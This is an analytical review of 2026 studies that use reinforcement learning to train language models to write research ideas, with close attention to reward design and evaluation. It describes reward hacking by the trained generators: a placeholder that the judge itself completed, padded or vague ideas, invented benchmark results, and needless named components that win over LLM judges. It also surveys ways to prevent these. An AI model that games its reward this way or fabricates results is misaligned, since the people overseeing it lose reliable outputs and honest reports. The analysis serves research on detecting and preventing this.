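Three groups published work in 2026 that used reinforcement learning to train language models to write research ideas, each with a different kind of reward. Two of them printed ideas from before and after training, so we can check the texts for stylistic drift. The third described several ways its generator had exploited the reward.

### A tournament judged on citations

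Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Thinker to read the title and abstract of a published paper and write a title and abstract for a follow-up study. Its reward came from the 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge, their model that predicts which of two papers has more citations.

For each published paper, the policy writes eight ideas. The judge compares every pair, which takes 28 comparisons. An idea's reward is the fraction of its seven comparisons that it wins, so an idea that beats five others earns 5/7. Tong and colleagues chose this design because there is no agreed scale for scoring a single research idea, and comparing two is easier.

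A win rate doesn't record how close each comparison was. If the judge's verdicts rank the eight ideas in a strict order, the rewards are 0, 1/7, 2/7, up to 1. GRPO then gives the best idea an advantage of +1.53 and the worst −1.53, whether the best idea is far better than the rest or only slightly better worded. The KL penalty did little to restrain the policy, because its coefficient was 0.001, a thirtieth of the coefficient used to train the judge.

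To test the trained model, Tong and colleagues had it and its starting version each write an idea for the same paper. Three large language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which idea was better. Tong and colleagues also trained a second generator using the 4-billion-parameter judge from before its citation training. The table shows how often each 30-billion-parameter generator beat its starting version, with 200 papers in each column.

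| Reward model | Papers from January–July 2025 | Papers from August–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Judge | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Same model without citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |

The generator trained with Scientific Judge did better on both sets than the one trained with the untrained judge, and the gap on the second set is too large to attribute to chance. But most of the improvement did not need citation data. On the first set, the win rate was 73.0% with the untrained judge and 81.5% with Scientific Judge, which correspond to leads of 0.99 and 1.48 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The untrained judge therefore produced two-thirds of the gain on the first set, and it produced 55% on the second.

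### Two readings of the untrained judge's success

On a favourable reading, even a small general-purpose model can recognize a good idea. The untrained judge scored 58.1% on the citation test, where guessing would score 25%, and a reward that is right more often than chance can improve a policy.

The other explanation is that the untrained judge and the three evaluators are all language models and share tastes in wording. Tong and colleagues also used the same prompt for the reward and the evaluation, presenting the two ideas as papers published at the same time and asking which has the higher citation count. Any cue that language models overrate when they answer that question would raise the reward during training and the win rate afterwards.

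Tong and colleagues defend their evaluators by showing that the majority vote picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But this accuracy may not carry over to the generator's abstracts, which report invented results.

Before training, the 30-billion-parameter model's ideas won 37.5% of comparisons against GPT-5.2's, and after training they won 61.0%. GPT-5.2 was one of the three evaluators, so a preference for its own style would have counted against Scientific Thinker. A model of this size may have learned to have better ideas than GPT-5.2, but it seems at least as likely that it learned what wins when evaluators are asked this particular question, which GPT-5.2 had never been trained on.

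Both readings are probably partly right, but the published results can't show in what proportion. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on language models to evaluate the ideas and that nobody has carried the ideas out.

### Scientific Thinker's ideas before and after training

The appendix prints three pairs of ideas. In each pair, the abstract written after training is longer.

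| Subject of the original paper | Words before training | Words after training |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 196 | 212 |
| Financial reasoning | 188 | 216 |
| Reasoning with software tools | 127 | 160 |

The total word count rises by 15%, even though the prompt asks for an abstract of moderate length. Three pairs that the researchers picked as illustrations can't establish a trend, but they are a good reason to count words across all 400 test papers.

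All six abstracts report experiments that nobody ran. The starting model's abstract on software tools already claims better accuracy than "single-agent baselines" and lower latency. The prompt encourages this by asking for an abstract like that of a typical academic paper. Training with a reward based on real abstracts didn't remove the habit in these examples. They don't show whether Scientific Judge rewards it, because the starting model already invented results in every abstract, leaving no room for an increase.

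The invented results also contain mistakes. One idea from a trained generator includes a claim of "zero-shot generalization" to new tools "with only a few demonstration examples", although zero-shot means without any examples. Another is a method meant to stop training from narrowing the range of a model's answers, but in its reported results the answers have lower entropy than with the standard method, which normally means a narrower range. The evaluators preferred both ideas, and none of their printed reasons mentions either problem.

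Most of the reasons concern an idea's substance, or at least its likely popularity. GLM-5 preferred one idea from the trained generator because researchers adopt changes to a reward function more readily than changes to earlier stages of training. Gemini 3 Pro listed "better-branded" among the same idea's merits. The starting version called its method "distributional priming", an ordinary phrase, while the trained version gave its method a formal name and an acronym, UG-VR.

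In the financial example, the idea before training was to have a model notice gaps in company filings and ask for the missing data. After training, the idea was to update a model continuously from live market prices, using a variant of GRPO. All three evaluators cited the new idea's fit with current research interests. The problem and the mechanism both changed, so this isn't stylistic exploitation. One would expect this shift from a reward that predicts citations, and a developer who wanted sound but unfashionable proposals would consider it a fault.

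### A reward model that reads the research goal

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, argue that Scientific Judge can rely on surface cues, such as the phrasing of results or the popularity of a topic, because its data compares papers with different aims. Their own reward model takes both a research goal and an idea for reaching it as input.

They started from about a million computer science papers published between 2010 and 2024 and drew a balanced sample of 100,000. A language model turned each paper into a goal of four to six sentences and an idea of eight to twelve sentences, with instructions to leave out results, comparisons and claims of superiority. They labelled each paper with one of five classes based on its citations per year, from at most 0.32 in the lowest class to at least 40 in the highest. They trained the reward model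 on half of the sample and the generator on the other half, so the two shared no training papers.

The reward model is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that predicts the class. On new papers it predicted the exact class 48.0% of the time and was within one class 90.6% of the time. GPT-5 without training predicted the exact class 27.7% of the time. The rank correlation between the reward model's predictions and the true classes was 0.756.

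Like the length correlations on RewardBench 2, that figure mixes texts with different goals, so it is weak evidence of what a policy would learn. Kale and colleagues also trained simple models that use only which words a text contains. The best of these reached a correlation of 0.506 from the goal alone and 0.547 from the goal and the idea together. For these models, most of the predictable part of citations therefore comes from the choice of problem. The Qwen model may get much more from the idea, but the published tests don't separate the idea's contribution from the goal's.

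The training data has a related gap. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the data never includes two ideas for the same goal with different outcomes. The reward model has to infer what makes one idea better than another from papers with different goals, which is the weakness Kale and colleagues identified in Scientific Judge.

The generator is also an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. It first learned to imitate ideas from real papers, then trained with a variant of GRPO, writing four ideas per goal. The reward has only five possible values (0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5), one for each class. If all four ideas fall in the same class, the policy learns nothing from that goal. If one idea is a class above the other three, its advantage is +1.73 and theirs are −0.58. A small change in wording affects the update only if it moves an idea into a different class, in which case it determines the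 whole update.

### How much the evaluators disagree

Kale and colleagues evaluated the generators on 7,472 new goals. Three OpenAI models compared each generated idea with the idea from the real paper and judged the generated one "impactful" if its expected contribution was comparable or greater.

| Evaluator | Starting model | After imitating real ideas | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
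| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

The share of ideas accepted by majority vote rose from 30.7% to 51.7%. The absolute figures mean little, since GPT-4.1 accepted four times as many of the final model's ideas as GPT-5.1 did. The direction is much more reliable because all three evaluators ranked the final model first. Reinforcement learning multiplied the odds of a favourable verdict by about two for GPT-4o, four for GPT-4.1 and seven for GPT-5.1, the strictest evaluator. We would expect the opposite order if the generator had merely learned tricks that fool weaker models.

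However, all three evaluators followed the same instructions, which favour ideas that look specific. They had to treat specificity as a criterion, reject anything vague, generic or routine, and avoid inferring missing technical details. An idea that describes a mechanism can pass when a more general one fails, but an evaluator who only reads the idea can't tell whether the mechanism would work.

Kale and colleagues also report a score that weights each success by the real paper's citation class, from 1 for the lowest to 5 for the highest. The reported scores don't match this definition. The final model had 3,860 successes by majority vote, and the test goals are spread almost evenly over the classes, so its average score per goal should be at least 0.93, but the paper gives 0.76. The unweighted rates are safer to use.

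### The face anti-spoofing example

Face anti-spoofing means detecting whether a camera is pointed at a live face or at a photograph, screen or mask. One of the test goals is to adapt a vision transformer, a common type of image-processing network, to combine colour, infrared and depth images for this task without large labelled datasets.

The starting model's 252-word output describes a standard design. Each kind of image has its own encoder, a fusion module combines their outputs, and the system trains first on unlabelled data and then on the task. None of these parts has a name.

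After reinforcement learning, the idea is 232 words long and has six new names, each with an abbreviation. The system, MAViT, contains a Multi-modal Input Processor and a Multi-Modal Fusion Block, and has a special pre-training task made up of a Contrastive Task and a Rotation Task. According to the text, MAViT achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets with far fewer labelled samples than traditional methods. The datasets aren't named, and nobody had built the system.

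The generator's instructions prohibit any discussion of evaluation or expected outcomes, and they list words to avoid, including "novel", "state-of-the-art" and "superior". The trained model's idea uses all three, while the versions written by the starting model and by the model that had only imitated real ideas use none of the prohibited words.

It's unclear why the claim appeared. The ideas that trained the reward model were supposed to contain no results, though Kale and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the automatic extraction could have reached both models. The claim may not have earned any reward itself. Published papers that name six modules usually also claim state-of-the-art results, so a policy rewarded for naming modules could learn to add the claim too. Deleting the sentence and rescoring the idea would show whether the reward model gives credit for it.

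Kale and colleagues read the example as a gain in specificity, and describe the final model's ideas as more oriented towards implementation, with clearer interactions between modules. Their reading has some merit, because the trained version gives the levels at which fusion happens and the two pre-training tasks, so an experimenter would know more about where to start.

Some of the specificity is only naming, though. The Multi-Modal Fusion Block does largely the same job as the starting version's unnamed fusion module. Other details are inconsistent. The Contrastive Task is supposed to be self-supervised, meaning it needs no labels, but it contrasts real faces with fake ones. Someone would have to label which faces are fake, which conflicts with the goal of not depending on labels.

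### The same pattern in the other examples

The paper prints four more examples, on image classification from few samples, emergency messages, cracks in road surfaces, and charging batteries together with supercapacitors. Across all five examples, the starting model never names its system, the model trained to imitate real ideas names it in two (SSL4Few and ER-Mind), and the final model names it in three (MAViT, EMERGENCY and Dilated-DBCRNet). So the naming began with imitation, before the reward had any influence.

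Reinforcement learning more clearly increased the number of parts in the proposed ideas. For road cracks, the starting model proposes an ordinary encoder–decoder network with an attention module. The final model proposes an image pyramid with two branches, a crack-specific filter and a second two-branch network with three further kinds of component. One of those branches processes "warped images", with no explanation of what warps them or why. The emergency idea includes a loss that penalizes hallucinated data (information the language model has made up) but doesn't describe how the system would recognize it. Kale and colleagues' comments on the road-crack example list most of the components as reasons the idea is better.

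The charging example best supports their reading. The final model describes a procedure that an engineer could test, in which the system connects the power sources in parallel once their voltages differ by more than a threshold, then charges them one at a time while checking for overcharging.

None of these four ideas includes a claimed benchmark result, so the one in the face anti-spoofing idea may be unusual. Kale and colleagues could settle this by counting the prohibited words in all 7,472 ideas from each model.

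Length can't explain the improvement. During reinforcement learning, Kale and colleagues stopped every idea at 256 tokens (a little under 200 words), so the policy couldn't earn reward by writing more. The face anti-spoofing idea is longer because the evaluation limit was 500 tokens. The cap doesn't stop a policy from packing more components into the same space, and may even encourage this if each one raises the reward.

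Whether that counts as stylistic exploitation depends on what the components contribute. Giving an ordinary module a new name is a stylistic change. A component that solves a stated problem adds substance, while one that the text never connects to the problem only appears to. A specialist needs some time to tell these two kinds of component apart, but the policy can add another component in half a sentence.

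### A placeholder that the judge completed

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy to propose methods that match those in published papers. The research questions came from papers accepted at ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2025. The policy proposed a method for each question, and a judge built on a 120-billion-parameter language model compared the proposal with the paper's abstract. The reward was 1 if the core methods matched and 0 otherwise. The rationale for this design is that language models are better at detecting similarity than at recognizing novelty.

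Salimi and colleagues tried more than 50 prompting strategies for the judge and found several forms of reward hacking. Some generators wrote excessively long ideas, while others wrote ideas that were very specific but irrelevant, or vague and generic.

In one exploit, the generator wrote a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." where the method should have been. The judge had been given the question and the published abstract, and while reasoning about the proposal it filled in an idea of its own. It then compared that idea with the abstract, found a close match and gave a reward of 1.

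This differs from stylistic exploitation because the substance was missing and the judge supplied it. Counterfactual edits to the wording would not reveal the fault, and correcting for length and tone would not fix it. The exploit needed a judge that writes out its reasoning and has access to the right answer. Kale and colleagues' reward model meets neither condition, and Scientific Judge writes out its reasoning but has no answer to copy.

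### Making the judge harder to fool

To compare judges, Salimi and colleagues had seven experts label 177 proposals, including some that had exploited earlier judges. In the table, precision is the share of rewarded proposals that deserved the reward, and recall is the share of deserving proposals that received it.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of text embeddings | 0.58 | 0.69 |
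| Overlap of key terms | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Checklist of the paper's methodological elements | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Single language model, one verdict | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Staged review of novelty | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Salimi and colleagues used the last judge. Two copies of the language model each break the proposal and the abstract into their methods and challenge each other's analysis, and a third copy reads the debate and gives the verdict. Salimi and colleagues accepted the judge's low recall because failing to reward a good idea slows training, but rewarding an empty one teaches the policy to write more ideas like it.

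The judge's perfect precision rests on about 17 cases. The accuracy and recall that Salimi and colleagues report imply that about 56 of the 177 proposals deserved a reward and that the judge rewarded about 17 of them. Seventeen correct verdicts out of 17 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%. Salimi and colleagues also chose the judge by its performance on these same proposals, which makes the precision estimate optimistic. The proposals came from earlier training runs, so they can't include exploits that a policy would discover only by training against the final judge, which was done without a KL penalty.

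To guard against length bias in the training algorithm, they used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. They explain that ordinary GRPO can give longer texts more influence on each update regardless of quality. The variant removes this bias, but any preference for length in the judge would remain.

Unlike Tong and colleagues and Kale and colleagues, they also report ratings from human experts. The experts scored ideas for 30 open questions from PhD candidates, without knowing which system had written each idea. On a five-point scale, the trained model averaged 3.43 for novelty, against 2.83 for the starting model, and 3.38 for effectiveness, against 2.93. Its feasibility score was slightly lower, at 3.13 against 3.29. Selection may explain part of the advantage, because the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and picked one as the most novel.

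The drop in feasibility looked much larger when a language model compared ideas in pairs than when it scored them one at a time. On the ICLR questions, the trained model without selection scored 1.39 in the pairwise comparison and the starting model scored 5.00. With individual scoring, the figures were 3.82 and 4.02. Pairwise scores are relative to the other systems compared, so a small but consistent disadvantage can produce a large gap. Salimi and colleagues attribute the drop to a known trade-off between novelty and feasibility. Their reward may also contribute, because its judge is instructed to ignore datasets, evaluation and experimental set-up, which are much of what makes a study feasible.

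*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains an idea generator with a checklist. An LLM judge scores each idea 0 or 1 on every requirement. If the idea fails a requirement, the judge must quote the passage at fault and suggest a revision. The judge must give 0 if the idea is too vague to assess or if it cannot decide between the two scores.

If the idea passes, the judge outputs only the score and doesn't have to quote the words that meet the requirement. A judge that fills in gaps as it reads could therefore still pass a placeholder. Requiring a quotation for passes as well would make that harder, because a placeholder contains nothing to quote. It wouldn't stop a generator from claiming results on two benchmarks, since the judge could quote the claim.

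## Methods for keeping style out of the reward

The idea generators described so far used fairly simple protections against stylistic exploitation, such as a token limit or a list of words to avoid. More general corrections change the preference data or the reward model's internal activations, combine several reward models, or, in two systems built for research ideas, change what the judge or reward model reads.

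### Adding pairs to the preference data

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases they had measured. They trained on pairs in which the biased style loses. They started with pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. The preferred answer stayed the winner. They fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary Arena comparisons to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

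Afterwards, the reward models disagreed with the human majority less often on vagueness (down 22.8 percentage points), jargon (down 17.1) and length (down 3.4). Average accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the original reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophancy less often than people did.

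Overcorrection is easy because the feature always loses in the added pairs. In the Skywork sample, when only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. Adding nine pairs in which jargon loses for every 100 of those would lower its win rate to 50%, and adding more would teach the reward model to penalize jargon. Lists won 65.5% of such pairs, so reaching 50% would take 31 added pairs per 100. But people do like lists, so a 50% target would be too low.

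The added pairs also don't isolate style, because the losing answer was already worse. If a reward model ranked the original pair correctly by a wide margin, it learns little from the new pair. Pairs that differ only in style should work better. Zhang and colleagues created a strong preference for bold text with a few hundred such pairs, so a similar number, labelled as ties, might remove a style preference.

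RRM (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) also relies on extra data but uses ties differently. It takes two answers to some other prompt, attaches them to the current prompt and labels the pair a tie, because neither answer addresses it. The loss is smallest when both get the same score, so training penalizes a reward model for scoring the longer or more confident one higher.

These neutral examples don't require a list of biases or any rewriting, so they could also reduce preferences that nobody has identified. But they only cover off-topic answers, so a reward model that recognizes such answers could learn to ignore style in them and keep rewarding it everywhere else.

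### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. To find the direction for hedging, they run the model on direct and hedged versions of the same answers. They record the activation h at the last token of each text, which is a long list of numbers, then subtract the average for the direct answers from the average for the hedged ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the direction p. When the model scores a new text, they replace its activation with

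h − α·(p·h)·p

where p·h is the component of h along p, and α sets how much of it to remove. With α = 1, nothing remains in that direction. To correct several biases at once, they make the directions perpendicular to one another and subtract each component.

If the reward model's last layer computes the score as w·h, where w is a list of learned weights, the correction is equivalent to

new score = old score − α·(w·p)·(p·h)

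p·h measures how hedged the text is, and w·p measures how much credit the reward model gives for hedging. The correction is a style penalty or bonus, like a length penalty, except that the model's activations and weights determine its size. With α = 1, the hedged and direct examples used to compute p have the same average score.

The table shows the effect on the five reward models from the length and hedging experiments. The second column shows how often each model picks a padded correct maths solution over a wrong one. The third gives the accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged and the wrong one isn't (negative values are gains). The last gives accuracy on RewardBench 2 with all the corrections applied together, including those for stated confidence and for an answer's position in a list.

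| Reward model | Picks padded correct solution, before → after | Points lost to hedging, before → after | RewardBench 2 accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 | 26.4% → 25.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 | 89.4% → 88.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 | 69.8% → 68.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 | 85.4% → 85.4% |
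| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 | 79.8% → 77.9% |

DeBERTa's drop in accuracy on padded solutions is in a sense a success, because its earlier accuracy came from their length. For the other models, the correction recovered much of the accuracy lost to padding, and general accuracy fell only slightly.

After the uniform correction, the reward models' preference for hedging depended on whether they had ranked the plain answers correctly, a better result than the indifference that might be expected. On questions where a model had ranked the plain answers correctly, it still scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one more than half the time, in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Where it had ranked them wrongly, it favoured the hedged version in 18 of the 20. The large penalty on every hedge had apparently hidden a weaker signal about whether the answer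 was right.

The signal is weak, however. On maths questions where the Llama-based Skywork model could identify the correct answer, it always scored the direct version above the hedged one before the correction, but only 59.9% of the time afterwards. A policy trained on the corrected model would therefore be rewarded for hedging some answers it should state plainly.

The right removal strength also varies between reward models. For stated confidence (low, medium or high), full removal raised the correlation between the reward model's preferred confidence label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork model built on Qwen 8B. For the AllenAI model, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.27 to 0.10, while half removal raised it to 0.33.

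Fein and colleagues also tested the length correction in best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval prompts. The average absolute correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five models. For this test they computed new directions from AlpacaEval answers instead of reusing the ones from maths, and a developer of idea generators would probably have to compute new ones from proposals. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy against a corrected reward model, the setting in which Lamparth and colleagues found that fixing one bias can strengthen another.

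Some biases do not lie along one direction. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove the preference for agreeing with the user, the AllenAI model accepted a user's wrong suggestion on maths more often (88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%) and a helpful one much less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%). The preference for a particular model's phrasing is also hard to remove with this method.

### Combining several reward models

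Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust a text when their scores disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared averaging the scores, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average. They found that the cautious rules reduced reward hacking. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a theoretical paper without experiments, derives all three from one formula:

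cautious score = −λ·log(average of exp(−r/λ))

The average runs over the reward models' scores r. λ is the strength of the KL penalty, and the paper reuses it to set the degree of caution. A very large λ gives the plain average and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the average minus 1/(2λ) times the variance.

Suppose eight reward models give a proposal 2 points and two give it −1. The average is 1.4 and the lowest score is −1. With λ = 1, the cautious score is 0.43 and the variance rule gives 0.6, which is close. With λ = 0.25, the variance rule gives −1.8, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores.

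In the earlier worked example, a single reward model that gave style a weight of 0.3 moved average style by 6.0 at the strongest optimization (k = 5). Now suppose the reward models in an ensemble agree about substance but give style different weights, averaging 0.3. The cautious score cuts the shift to 3.0 if the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, and to 0.6 if the standard deviation is 0.3. If every member gives style the same weight, the shift is still 6.0.

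An ensemble protects against a stylistic preference only when its members disagree about it. All of Zhang and colleagues' reward models favoured bold text, so combining them would do little to stop a drift towards it. Members trained on the same preference labels are likely to share other preferences too. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested ensembles with best-of-n and PPO in *Helping or Herding?* (2024), and concluded that they reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because members can have the same faults. Using the lowest of the members' scores sometimes did worse than averaging them.

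For proposals, an ensemble of reward models, each trained on a different label (citations, journal tiers or expert ratings), would have more varied errors than several models trained on the same label. All three labels may still favor a fashionable topic or a confident abstract.

### Telling a judge which style to discount

Ji and colleagues built SciStyleExtractor to accompany SciStyleBench, their benchmark of 15 versions of each idea. The extractor takes an idea and outputs its type of style, how far its wording departs from neutral, and an instruction for the judge, such as not to reward rhetorical elaboration. The judge, whose weights don't change, then scores the original text with this output attached.

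The extractor is a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Ji and colleagues first trained it on example notes. They then ran a judge once with an ideal note and once with the extractor's note, and trained the extractor to reduce the KL divergence between the judge's two output distributions. This taught the extractor to write notes that have the same effect on the judge as the ideal ones.

Averaged over the four general-purpose judges and three literature settings, the Style Bias Index fell from 0.566 to 0.501, substance recognition rose from 0.504 to 0.759, and the Adversarial Win Rate rose from 0.554 to 0.899. Results for individual judges were less uniform.

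| Judge | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |

The index of sensitivity to style rose for the two strongest judges, in all three literature settings for the larger Qwen model and in two of three for DeepSeek-V3.2. The index also counts random variation, so these judges may have started using a wider range of scores rather than become more sensitive to style. Even so, the extractor did not have the effect on them that its name implies.

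The high Adversarial Win Rate may also be misleading, because a judge can win every adversarial pair just by marking down polish. When Ji and colleagues replaced the trained extractor's notes with notes from a general-purpose language model, the smallest Qwen judge won every adversarial pair, but its substance recognition fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and its Style Bias Index doubled. They call this overcorrection. Simply prompting judges to consider the influence of style achieved little, with average scores of 0.581, 0.551 and 0.571 on the three metrics.

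The largest uncertainty is whether the extractor learned to recognize style in general or only the rewrites in SciStyleBench. Ji and colleagues trained it on 2,000 pairs, but they don't say whether they kept the test ideas, or any type of rewrite, out of training. An extractor trained on DeepSeek-V3's "hollow" and "flawed" rewrites could learn their typical wording and give the judge a cue to which idea was weaker. That would explain why a module for detecting style improved the recognition of substance so much. A fair test would use rewrites by another model and leave some types out of training. This would matter especially in reinforcement learning, where a policy can arrive at styles that no benchmark includes.

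The method also depends on a judge that follows instructions. With the fixed pool of literature, it raised OpenReviewer's substance recognition only from 0 to 0.02. A reward model that converts an activation directly into a score is trained to score text rather than follow notes about it, so a developer would have to change the text.

### Scoring a neutral rewrite

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use neutral rewriting to keep style out of the reward. Their system trains an idea generator to suit one researcher. They collected 400 research requests submitted to an online ideation service, and five language models each wrote an idea for every request. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) also rated them, as stand-ins for other researchers.

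Gu and colleagues trained a separate 27-billion-parameter Qwen reward model on each rater's scores. The training loss compares the five ideas for the same request, which Kale and colleagues' citation data doesn't allow. On 80 validation requests, each reward model ordered its own rater's pairs best, getting 77% right for the first PhD researcher and 80% for the second. The model trained on Claude Haiku's ratings got only 46% of the second researcher's pairs right, slightly worse than guessing. The accuracies for models tested on their own rater's pairs are somewhat optimistic, because Gu and colleagues used the same 80 requests to decide which version of each model to keep.

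The policy is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes eight ideas per request and trains with GRPO. A frozen Qwen model rewrites each idea in plain language. Its instructions are to change only the wording, to remove hype and unsupported certainty, and not to strengthen the novelty or turn hypotheses into findings. The reward is

R = taste − faithfulness − novelty − feasibility − significance − coherence − format − length

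Taste is the reward model's score for the rewritten idea, and the other terms are penalties. A second frozen Qwen model grades five qualities from 0 to 4, and the penalty for each quality is (4 − grade)/4. A response in the wrong format loses 2 points. The length penalty is zero up to 2,000 characters, then rises linearly to 2 points at 4,000.

Suppose an idea has a taste score of 4.6, quality grades of 3, 3, 2, 3 and 4, and a length of 2,500 characters. It loses 1.25 points for quality and 0.5 for length, so its reward is 2.85. The same penalties weigh more heavily in the policies trained for the PhD researchers, because the researchers' scale spans 4 points and the language models' scale spans 7.

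Neutral rewriting reduces the style that the reward model sees but leaves the model's bias in place. In the earlier worked example, style drifted by b·σt²/λ. If only a fraction f of an idea's extra style survives the rewrite, the reward depends on f·t instead of t, and the drift becomes f·b·σt²/λ. A rewriter that removes nine-tenths of the style therefore cuts the drift tenfold, and this holds for any style the rewriter treats as wording. Rewriting should also help with the preference for a particular model's phrasing that Fein and colleagues couldn't remove, since the same model words every idea the reward model reads.

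Rewriting has limits, however. The quality grader reads the original idea, so polished writing can still increase the reward by raising those five grades, although the grader is instructed not to reward length, jargon or claims of novelty. A rewriter told to preserve content will also keep unnecessary components and broad, untestable claims. If the rewriter repairs a confused idea, the policy is rewarded for the rewriter's work, much as it was rewarded for the judge's work in the placeholder exploit.

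### How much the rewriting contributed

Gu and colleagues tested the finished policies in blind comparisons on requests they had held out of policy training. The table's last column gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven, in either direction.

| Who judged | TIGER's opponent | TIGER's wins | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First PhD researcher | GPT-4.1 | 19 of 30 | 0.20 |
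| Second PhD researcher | GPT-4.1 | 17 of 30 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-4.1 | 46 of 76 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-4.1 | 52 of 76 | 0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | 43 of 76 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | TIGER without rewriting | 45 of 76 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | TIGER without the taste score | 51 of 76 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | TIGER without quality penalties | 69 of 76 | below 0.001 |

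The results for the two human researchers are compatible with no preference, and GPT-4.1 is an old model by 2026 standards. Performing comparably to it is still respectable for an 8-billion-parameter model. The training clearly changed the policy, since Terra chose TIGER over the untrained Qwen model in 60 of 76 comparisons. Terra also chose TIGER by the same margin when the reward model picked the best of eight ideas from the untrained model.

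There is better evidence that the policies learned the tastes of individual judges. Terra, Gemini and Haiku each compared ideas from the policy trained for that judge with ideas from the policies trained for the other two. They read neutral rewrites of the ideas, so hype could have had little effect on their choices. The policy trained for another judge won only 52 of the 180 comparisons.

The evidence that rewriting helps is much weaker than the evidence for the quality penalties. Without the penalties, the policy wrote ideas that Terra almost always rejected, even though the taste score came from neutral rewrites. The reward model evidently had faults that the policy could exploit even after rewriting, and with the KL coefficient set to 0, nothing else kept the policy close to its starting point.

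Rewriting may still help. The policy's instructions already asked for plain, restrained language, so the rewriter had less to remove. Terra is also a poor judge of this question, because it supplied the ratings that trained the reward model. If those ratings favoured polish, a policy trained without rewriting could learn the style Terra rates highly, and Terra's ratings would then understate the benefit of rewriting. Counting hype, hedges and unsupported claims in the two policies' ideas, or asking the PhD researchers to compare the ideas, would answer the question more directly.

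The effect is hard to judge by reading the one printed example. The request was for ideas on creating environments where language models learn to use tools. The untrained model proposed a framework with "evolving state and multi-agent interaction" and named no earlier work. The policy trained on Haiku's ratings proposed a controlled comparison between environments that check each change of state with explicit rules and environments that leave it to a language model's text. The reward model's score for the neutral rewrite rose from 3.27 to 4.64.

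The second idea is more testable, so much of the gain looks deserved. But its description is also longer, at about 140 words compared with 97, and it names ten existing systems and benchmarks. A neutral rewriter would keep those names, and LLM judges favour varied sources more strongly than researchers do. Rescoring the idea without the names that the experiment doesn't need would show how much of the 1.37-point rise came from them.

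Gu and colleagues acknowledge that someone still needs to check whether the rewriter preserves content. A developer could do this by passing SciStyleBench's versions of an idea through the rewriter and scoring the results. The plain, overconfident and grand-narrative versions should get nearly equal scores, and the hollow and flawed versions should score lower. If the hollow version scored as high as the first three, the rewriter would be adding substance that the idea lacked.
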